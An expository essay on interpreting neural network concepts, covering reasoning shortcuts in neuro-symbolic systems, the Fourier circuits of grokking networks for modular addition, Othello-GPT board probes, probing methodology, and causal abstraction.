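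Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Exchanging two values at a time doesn't detect all of these symmetries. For example, the values of three images might each have to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2. Exchanging any two values breaks a rule, but rotating all three gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, and both fit. These rotations are automorphisms, and labelling any one of the images would exclude them.

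Sometimes one label is not enough. If four images stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well, there are eight ways to assign a different digit to each image. Labelling the first image as 0 also fixes the last as 3, but the middle two could still be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, so one of them needs a label too.

For larger sets of rules, a computer has to do the search. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that either lists the shortcuts or proves that none exist. They also proved that confirming there are no shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means a single example is enough to show that a shortcut exists, but no known method can quickly rule out all shortcuts in every case.

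### Pedestrians and red lights

Two of the 27 readings in the driving task show how little we can learn about the network's concepts from its answers. In the table, "exchanged" means the network mistakes red lights for pedestrians and vice versa, and "merged" means it reports a red light whenever either is present.

| Actual scene | Intended | Exchanged | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither |
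| red light | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| both | both | both | red light |
| Correct answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Scenes with both concepts correct | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

All three readings get every answer right, but if the four scenes are equally common, the two shortcuts get the concepts right only half the time. The gap can be even larger. Marconato and colleagues review a 2024 proof by Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues that if the rules leave enough ambiguity and the network can learn any function, the loss on the answers can be zero while the loss on the concepts grows without limit.

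Exchanging the concepts matters only when someone uses them for something other than getting correct answers under the training conditions. Suppose engineers install the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. Because the network has exchanged red lights and pedestrians, the ambulance would then drive on when there was a pedestrian in the road. The system's explanations would also be wrong, since it would give a red light as the reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be worthless, because it would apply to whatever activates the concept named "pedestrian".

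It is hard to know how often this happens in real applications. Marconato and colleagues cite many experiments in which systems with ordinary training learned shortcuts, including on BDD-OIA, the dashboard-camera dataset behind the simplified task. They also report that these systems tend to assign very high probabilities to concepts they have got wrong, so a high probability for "pedestrian" is no evidence that the network has learned the right concept.

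### The Sudoku puzzles that contained their own labels

Sometimes the training data contain concept labels that nobody noticed. In 2019, Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples by solving a softened version of a logic problem. They trained it together with an image classifier on Sudoku puzzles whose given digits were handwritten images. The combined system completed about 63% of new puzzles correctly. It seemed to have learned the rules of Sudoku and how to recognise the digits without anyone telling it which digit each image showed.

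The system couldn't have learned which digit is which from the rules of Sudoku, because they treat the nine digits alike. If someone replaces every 1 with a 2, every 2 with a 3 and so on, a correct grid remains correct. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to relabel the digits. Any information about which is which has to come from the solutions.

Oscar Chang, Lampros Flokas and Hod Lipson found in 2020 that the solutions used to train SATNet directly revealed the labels of the digit images. A completed grid contains the given digits as well as the missing ones, so comparing SATNet's output with the whole grid also gave the classifier the correct label for every image in the puzzle. When they removed these leaked labels by comparing only the cells that had been empty, SATNet solved none of the test puzzles.

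Marconato and colleagues list this work among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts. Strictly speaking, it shows a different failure, because without the leak SATNet got the answers wrong too. The labels for the empty cells contain information about the digits, but training failed to use it. In 2021, Sever Topan, David Rolnick and Xujie Si restored performance without the leaked labels by first grouping the digit images by appearance, so the solutions were needed only to determine which digit each group represented.

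### What the remedies add

The remedies for shortcuts either give a concept more of a role or supply more of the mapping from outside. For the images of 2 and 4 that appear only with the sum 6, one can count what each addition leaves:

| Added to the training | Readings left |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7 |
| different digits must get different values | 6 |
| whether the first digit (the 2) is smaller than the second | 3 |
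| the product of the digits | 2 |
| both the comparison and the product | 1 |
| the label "2" for one of the images | 1 |

**Training on more tasks**, such as comparisons and products, makes more results depend on the digits. It also adds outside information, since people have to provide the right answers for the new tasks. The choice of tasks matters. Marconato and colleagues discuss training on the pairs (4, 5) and (2, 3), and claim that the sum and the product together leave only the intended reading. That seems to be a mistake, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the digits, so the network could still swap 2 and 3. Adding a comparison would prevent this.

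Designers can also add rules. If the driving system has a concept for green lights, a rule that a light is never both red and green helps separate red lights from pedestrians. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light breaks the rule whenever the pedestrian appears next to a green light. Such a rule adds only role, but it helps only if the data include such scenes. Adding one isn't always possible, since nobody can add a rule to arithmetic to make the digits easier to tell apart.

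Processing each object separately restricts the role a concept can have, and in the XOR task it reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one. In street scenes, the objects first have to be found, usually with outlines drawn by people or with another network that may make mistakes.

Another option is to train the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts. A network that reads both 2 and 4 as 3 will fail at this, because the concept 3 doesn't indicate which digit to draw. Contrastive learning has a similar effect. It trains the network to give the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. Designers have to choose the alterations carefully, since turning a 6 upside down produces a 9. These methods tie concepts more closely to the input but don't supply names for them, so they can prevent the network from merging two concepts but not from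 consistently swapping them.

**Concept labels.** The most direct remedy is to train the network on labels for the concepts in some of the images, which adds outside mapping. *Concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, have a layer of named concepts that every prediction passes through. People usually train this layer on concept labels and can later correct a value by hand to see how the prediction changes.

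Unlike the systems described so far, these models also learn the step from concepts to answer. Without concept labels, a model can get both steps wrong at once. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include no pair in which only the second digit is odd. A model could read even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learn to subtract the second value from the first. It would get every training example right, but for a 2 followed by a 3 it would answer −1 instead of 1. Concept labels can correct how such a model reads digits, but they don't guarantee that it learns the right rule.

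Labelling also takes a lot of work. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Another method needs only a few labelled examples of each concept, called *prototypes*, and the network classifies a new image by how close it is to them. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison of ten remedies, concept labels and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts on digit addition, but none of the four methods tested on the driving images, including these two, did so there.

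Large pretrained models could supply the labels, but they sometimes misidentify basic visual concepts. They can also score well with poorly grounded concepts. In 2025, Adam Stein and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when language models were asked to name the concepts in a task and write a program to solve it.

**Reporting uncertainty.** A method called *bears* trains several concept extractors, usually five to ten, and pushes them toward different shortcuts. In the driving task, one might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree on green lights. Their average is uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. This indicates which concepts lack a role or an outside mapping, so people can focus on labelling those concepts, but the method does not supply either one itself.

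A single network often can't express this uncertainty, because many designs treat concepts as independent. For an image of the bits 1 and 0 in the XOR task, the network should give a probability of one half each to (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it treats the bits as independent and gives each an even chance of being 1, it also assigns a quarter each to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. Emile van Krieken and colleagues later built a single network without this limitation. Its concept accuracy in unfamiliar conditions matched or exceeded that of bears.

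In *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, Kennington and Schlangen (2025) propose attaching each word to perceptual examples from the start. Each word has its own small classifier, which takes an object's features and returns the probability that the word fits. If a person calls an object "the red box", the object becomes a positive example for "the", "red" and "box". Objects that people described without those words are negative examples.

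The system finds the object a phrase refers to by multiplying, for each object, the probabilities that the words apply to it. Suppose the phrase is "red box". A red ball scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "box", while a red box scores 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.72, so the system picks the box. Kennington and Schlangen connect this with formal logic, because the classifier for "red" can serve as the interpretation of the predicate red(x). The classifier works from a camera image, so nobody has to list the red objects.

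This is outside mapping too, but people supply it by using words for things they can see. It is also concept supervision for one word at a time, so the network can't swap "red" and "box" as it could if people supervised only the final answer. The network still needs varied examples, because if every red thing in the training data were a box and every box were red, the two classifiers would have the same positive examples and the data wouldn't distinguish the words.

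Kennington and Schlangen acknowledge that combining words is a weakness, because the classifiers learn largely independently. Multiplying their scores works for "red box", but a small elephant might score badly on "small" because it is larger than most of the objects people call small. In a preliminary experiment, they multiplied the word vectors of a small language model by vectors from the visual classifiers. This raised the score on a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings from 0.78 to 0.81, and accuracy on an inference test from 0.49 to 0.56. Adding the vectors instead lowered both scores. The inference test has only two possible answers, so the original model did no better than guessing, and neither test involved images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that grounding helps a language model, and it doesn't test whether the model's words refer to what the classifiers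 recognise.

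## A network that adds numbers modulo 113

The systems that add handwritten digits get the rule for addition from people and have to learn which digit is which. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer that instead started with 113 arbitrary tokens and had to learn the rule for adding them. The paper explains how the transformer adds in such detail that this is probably the best case for inferring what activations mean from computation alone.

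Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 70 + 50 = 120 gives 7. A clock face does the same with 12. The network's input is two number tokens and an equals sign. Each token enters as a list with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the token for 1 is no more similar to the token for 2 than to the token for 57. A learned *embedding* table turns each token into 128 activations. An *attention* step then mixes the activations of the two number tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens, and 512 ordinary units process the result. The output is 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

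Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, which it couldn't have achieved just by memorizing sums. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

### Adding with cosines

After training, the embedding table arranges the numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of a full turn. The number a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the 128 activations, not the activation of a single unit. The network mainly uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

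The attention step and the 512 units combine the coordinates of the two numbers according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last weights then give each candidate answer c a score based on a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. For 70 + 50 on the circle with frequency 14, the numbers are:

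| | Position on the circle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 76/113 of a turn | −0.47 | −0.88 |
| 50 | 22/113 of a turn | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| their sum | 98/113 of a turn | 0.67 | −0.74 |

The cosine in the last row is (−0.47 × 0.34) − (−0.88 × 0.94) = 0.67. The number 7 is also at 98/113 of a turn, so its score is 0.67² + 0.74², which would be exactly 1 without rounding.

One circle isn't enough, because 15 is right next to 7 on it and scores 0.998. But on the circle with frequency 35, 15 scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets only about 1.4.

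### The evidence

The embedding table could have used any of 56 frequencies (k and 113 − k give the same cosine), but Nanda and colleagues found only six that were more than negligible. The weights from the 512 units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five main frequencies. The rest is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Each pattern multiplies one weighted sum of the units' activations. By the identities, each sum should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and the matching function accounts for 93% to 98% of the sum's variation.

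To check that the network depends on these quantities, the researchers replaced or removed parts of it and measured the loss on pairs it hadn't trained on. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00000024 |
| replace 433 of the 512 units with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
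| keep only the ten weighted sums | 0.00000012 |
| remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

The formula for the scores does better than the network it describes, which suggests that most of what the formula leaves out is noise. Four other networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) makes a similar claim about large language models.

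Calling one of these coordinates "the cosine of wa" therefore describes how the network uses it as well as the values it takes. The later layers multiply it by other coordinates and add the products, and the answers come out right because those operations are correct for cosines. The coordinates for the sixth frequency in the embedding table also follow a cosine, but later layers make little use of them, as they would of a "cat" unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero.

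*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must correlate with the property, the network must use that information, and misrepresentation must be possible. The five circles seem to meet all three. If someone gave the token for 70 the coordinates of 71, the identities would give the answer 8, and it would be natural to say the network had misrepresented 70 as 71.

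"Cosine" may still be a slightly too specific description of networks of this kind. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, also add perfectly as the number of units grows without limit. Addition requires activations that locate each number on a circle, and smooth cosines are one way to do that.

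### 112 readings of the tokens

Suppose someone reads every token as twice its usual number, modulo 113. The token for 70 now stands for 27, the token for 50 stands for 100, and the network's answer, the token for 7, stands for 14. The answer is still correct, since 27 + 100 = 127, which is 14 modulo 113.

The same is true for any multiplier u from 1 to 112, because ua + ub = u(a + b). No two tokens end up with the same number, since 113 is prime. These are the only assignments that preserve addition, because if the token for 1 stands for u, the token for 2 must stand for u + u, the token for 3 for u + u + u, and so on around to 0. There are 113! ways to assign the numbers to the tokens, a 185-digit number, and only 112 of them preserve addition. Addition narrows the choice far more than the rules of Sudoku do, but it doesn't determine which token is 1.

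One might hope that the cosines would settle it, since the network computes much more than a table of sums. But a different reading only changes which frequency each circle has:

cos(2π × 14 × a/113) = cos(2π × 7 × 2a/113)

If someone relabels every number as its double modulo 113, the circle with frequency 14 has frequency 7 under the new labels. Frequencies 42, 52, 41 and 35 become 21, 26, 36 and 39, respectively. The three identities still hold exactly, and no weight or activation has changed.

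Nothing about 7, 21, 26, 36 and 39 shows that they are the wrong frequencies. Two of Nanda and colleagues' other networks learned different sets, one with 2, 9, 19 and 31 and the other with 40, 44 and 53. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that any nonzero frequencies work for a closely related type of network if it has enough units. None of the five circles puts the numbers in their usual order, as a circle with frequency 1 would. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105.

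The training history doesn't favor the ordinary reading either. If someone doubled all the numbers in the training examples, every example would still be a correct sum, and the random starting weights don't favor any token. So a teleosemantic theory gives us no more reason to prefer the ordinary reading than a theory based on present role does.

The figure of 112 is correct only if an input token and an output token with the same name stand for the same number. This is also a convention, because the network has separate tables for inputs and outputs. The sums are still correct if we read every input as 5 more than usual and every output as 10 more. Allowing all such shifts gives 112 × 113 = 12,656 readings.

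One token means 1 and another means 2 because of how people use them. The researchers write "1" beside a certain place in the input list and "2" beside a certain score, and they use these numerals the way everyone else does, for instance to count apples. If the network also had to multiply, its computation would rule out every reading except the ordinary one, because ua × ub equals u(ab) only when u is 1. But this would fix only each token's position in the structure of arithmetic, so the tokens could still stand for the hours on a clock with 113 hours.

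### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks that give the same answers also compute them the same way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention and seemed to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong's team named this method the *clock*. Others had constant attention, so the attention step could only average the two embeddings, not multiply parts of one by parts of the other. These networks also reached perfect accuracy.

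The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint, which usually lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 12 + 6 all give 6, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this method the *pizza* because the regions around the lines look like slices.

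A midpoint can be on either side of the centre, so its angle is half the angle of the sum or the opposite of that. The units after the attention step deal with this by using absolute values. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which doubles the angle and ignores the side. The two methods then give a candidate c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

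The extra factor makes the pizza method less reliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, but so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, which have a different sum. Using several circles compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles still got every answer right. In the pizza network with one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

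They found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock as they gradually replaced constant attention with ordinary attention. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but this may be more true of the networks researchers choose to study than of all networks that can learn the task.

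### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine it modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way, but each circle still narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the right one. In the sum 70 + 50, one circle left both 7 and 15 as good candidates and another excluded 15. To compare units with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues use the 112 relabellings, multiplying the numbers by whatever turns a unit's frequency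 into 1.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that the clock does not occur naturally. They trained 703 networks of each of four types and examined the weighted sums that enter the units after attention. With either kind of attention, these sums mostly had the form cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + s), where the offset s differs between units. Such a sum depends only on the midpoint of the two points, as in the pizza. The same pattern appeared in a clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues.

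This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer have more in common than their names suggest. The claim that clocks don't occur is less certain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also applied Zhong and colleagues' measures, and the results for the two kinds overlapped but still differed markedly on one measure. Some units in the networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the angle of the sum, which requires multiplication. A different type of network, which generates a picture of the sum from pictures of the two numbers, also contains products of sines and cosines, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026). Whether there is one algorithm or two seems to depend mostly on how detailed the description is.

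The same choice arises for content. It is hard to accept that every difference in computational role is a difference in content, because the scores for 7 in two clock networks with different frequencies would then differ in content even though they do the same job. It seems better to compare the networks one stage at a time. In an ideal clock and an ideal pizza, the embeddings have the same content, because they place the numbers on circles and later layers use those positions to add. The final scores also have the same content. The networks differ in the middle, where the clock has a point that depends only on a + b, while the pizza's midpoint also depends on how far apart a and b are.

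Whether the midpoint also represents that distance depends on the theory of content. The distance affects the scores, so a strict role theorist would probably have to include it. On Shea's account, content depends on the relation that explains why the network succeeds. The distance explains only why some answers are less secure than others, so the midpoint represents only the sum, as the clock's point does. In either case, the choice of algorithm doesn't remove any relabellings. Multiplying every number by the same u permutes the frequencies in the pizza formula as it does in the clock formula, so both kinds of network leave 58 readings for addition modulo 59.

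## A network that tracks an Othello board

The researchers who analyzed the modular addition network could write down a formula for its scores. Most networks are too large or untidy for that, so researchers usually guess what some activations stand for and then test the guess. A much-studied example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*).

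Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, someone who has only a list of moves must replay the game to work out the colours.

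Each of the 60 playable squares is one token. The network has eight layers with 512 activations per token, and it learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It was never shown the rules or a picture of the board, or even told that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Memorization doesn't explain this accuracy. When Li and colleagues left out every training game that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible games, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

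To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the network's activations and predict whether a square is empty, black or white. Training a probe doesn't change the network. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum, while a nonlinear probe has a layer of hidden units between the activations and its output. For comparison, they also trained probes on an untrained network. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

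| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An untrained network preserves some information about the moves, but on that network a nonlinear probe is barely more accurate than a linear one. The drop in error to 1.7% on the trained network must therefore come largely from how training changed the activations.

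The network might not use this information, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing it would change the network's moves. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output switched to a different colour, repeating this in several layers because later layers otherwise drew on unedited activations. Then they compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, so this is good evidence that it calculates moves from something like a board.

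### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had done poorly because of the categories they were trained to predict, not because the network encoded the board in a complicated way. On the same network, linear probes were at most 75% accurate at predicting whether a disc was black or white, but 99.6% accurate at predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

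A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. If the activations encode ownership and turn separately, a linear probe can't recover the colour, but a nonlinear one can. The 75% accuracy fits this explanation because, averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that identified the empty squares and did no better than chance on the colours of the rest would be right about three quarters of the time.

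Encoding discs by owner is also more convenient for the task than encoding them by colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves only require knowing which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. The rule is then the same on every turn, while a network that used colours would need to switch between two versions. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

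They could edit the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. However, these edits don't settle whether the network represents colour or ownership, because Li and colleagues' edits by colour worked almost as well. On Black's turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "theirs" to "mine". The better evidence for ownership is that a simple probe can read it and that the attention heads sort the moves in the same way. Colour is still a fact about the game, but a probe has to compute it from ownership and whose turn it is, which the network represents separately.

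The rules also determine which discs are "mine" and which are "theirs". A legal move traps their discs between mine, so exchanging the two labels would make the network's choices illegal. But "black" can mean only "the player who moved first". If White moved first and the four starting discs had the opposite colours, every game would produce the same list of moves, and training would produce the same network.

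The rules also leave slightly open which square each token stands for. Reflecting the board across either long diagonal, or rotating it 180 degrees, leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, trade places. At least four assignments of squares to tokens, including the usual one, therefore fit the rules equally well. That is very few of the 60! ways to assign 60 squares to 60 tokens. People still have to specify which corner is A1 and that the tokens concern discs on a board.

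### What the probe might have learned

A list of moves completely determines the board. If the activations recorded only the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to apply the rules of Othello and work out the board from them. We would then learn little about the network from the probe's accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. Their *control task* randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and uses that tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these tags, so the probe has to memorize them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the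 control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three do equally well on real tags, but the large probe does almost as well on random ones, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. The doubt is reasonable because a probe can memorize a tag for "cat" only if the activations reveal that the word is "cat". Hewitt and Liang's own results also suggest that the activations matter. The first layer of ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

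*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a more radical objection, arguing that there is no difference between learning the task and probing for structure. To measure how much information the activations contain, one should use the best probe available. By this measure, under a mild assumption, the activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence does. The argument seems correct, but it makes information a very weak sign of meaning, since a plain list of Othello moves would also contain everything about the board. It matters more whether the information is in a form that the rest of the network can use.

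Random labels also can't test whether a probe has learned to replay a game, because they don't follow the game's rules. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed an experiment that replaces the rules with different ones instead of removing them. They trained a language model on programs for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. The programs use five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put one down. Each training text contains five starting grids, the grids that the program turns them into, and then the program, but none of the grids in between.

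After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. Probes trained on its activations as it wrote could predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. To test whether the probes were just executing a list of instructions recorded in the activations, Jin and Rinard changed the instructions' meanings. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". In another, which they call adversarial, they gave all five instructions new meanings. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new positions and directions from the old activations. If the activations only recorded the instructions, the new probes should do as well as the originals. The scores below combine accuracy on the three features.

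| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes do worse in every case, which suggests that the activations contain more than a list of instructions. The gap is larger for the adversarial meanings, but this may be because they make the robot's path harder to predict from any kind of record. Every adversarial instruction moves or turns the robot, while under the original meanings, picking up or putting down a marker leaves its position and direction unchanged. Exchanging left and right is a fairer comparison, and there the strongest probe makes up most of the difference, reducing the gap to 1.7 points from 5.9 for the linear probe.

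Training can favor these meanings because the starting and final grids show what each program does. But if someone read every grid as its mirror image, "turn left" would mean "turn right" in every training text, and the programs would still be correct. If all the data are consistent with both a world and its mirror image, the network's computations can't distinguish between them.

### Information, use and error

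The modular addition network seemed to meet the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for representation, which are information, use and possible misrepresentation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding draws these criteria from ideas that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept, and looks for ways to test them with probes and interventions.

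The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. In Harding's example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. Broadly, Harding counts activations as incorrect if later layers, responding to them in the usual way, process the input as if it had a property it lacks. The conditions contribute to a theory of representation but don't fully define it. They fit well with Shea's account of content.

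Othello-GPT meets the conditions of information and use, because probes can find the board in its activations and editing that board changes its moves. The edits also produce a kind of error. After an edit, the network chooses moves that fit the edited board rather than the actual one, so it seems right to say that it misrepresents the game. Mistakes that occur without editing would be even better evidence of misrepresentation. When the probe gets a square wrong, the fault could lie with the probe or the network. To find out, one could check whether the network's moves fit the true board or the one the probe decoded.

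*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the misrepresentation condition redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not mention error. In practice, the condition adds little once an intervention has shown that the network uses a state, since the same intervention produces a false state that the network then uses. The condition still matters for the theory, because without it a "cat" unit's response to a fox would not count as a mistake.

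### Matching a network to an algorithm

Editing a square tests a claim about one variable. *Causal abstraction* extends this test to a whole algorithm by checking whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives precise definitions, based on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern and by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

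One of their tasks has four items as input. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm first computes two variables, *left* (whether the first two items are equal) and *right* (whether the last two are), and then checks whether *left* and *right* agree. An *interchange intervention* tests whether a network does this too. In the experiments the items are short lists of numbers, but words make the steps easier to follow:

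1. Choose a base input, such as cat, cat, dog, dog, and a source input, such as cat, fox, dog, dog.
2. Run the algorithm on the source, where *left* is false. Then run it on the base with *left* set to false. Since *right* is true, the answer changes from "yes" to "no".
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly encode *left*. Then run it on the base, replacing its own activations for *left* with the recorded ones.
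4. Check whether the network now answers "no" as well.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree under every such intervention, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

Researchers still have to specify which activations encode *left*. They do this with an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, with a separate block for each variable. After replacing a block, they reverse the map and let the network continue. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has its own units. With a linear map, each variable can be a set of weighted sums over many units, like ownership in Othello-GPT. A nonlinear map can itself be a neural network. Researchers usually train the map to maximize the accuracy, which raises the same question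 as probes, because a powerful map could carry out the algorithm itself.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this problem is as bad as it could be. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- There are at most as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some list of activations leads to each possible output.
- The layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
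- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, if the alignment map can be as complex as necessary. Roughly, every state of a layer reveals which input it came from, so the map can work like an enormous lookup table. It can identify the inputs involved in an intervention and put the network in a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. This is the same problem as with Searle's wall, and it arises even though the definition covers interventions as well as the network's ordinary behavior.

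The experiments go further than the theorem, because the matching also works for networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order again or in the opposite order. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only those with 160 million or more learned the task. But with a nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy was essentially 100% for all sizes before training, when the weights were random.

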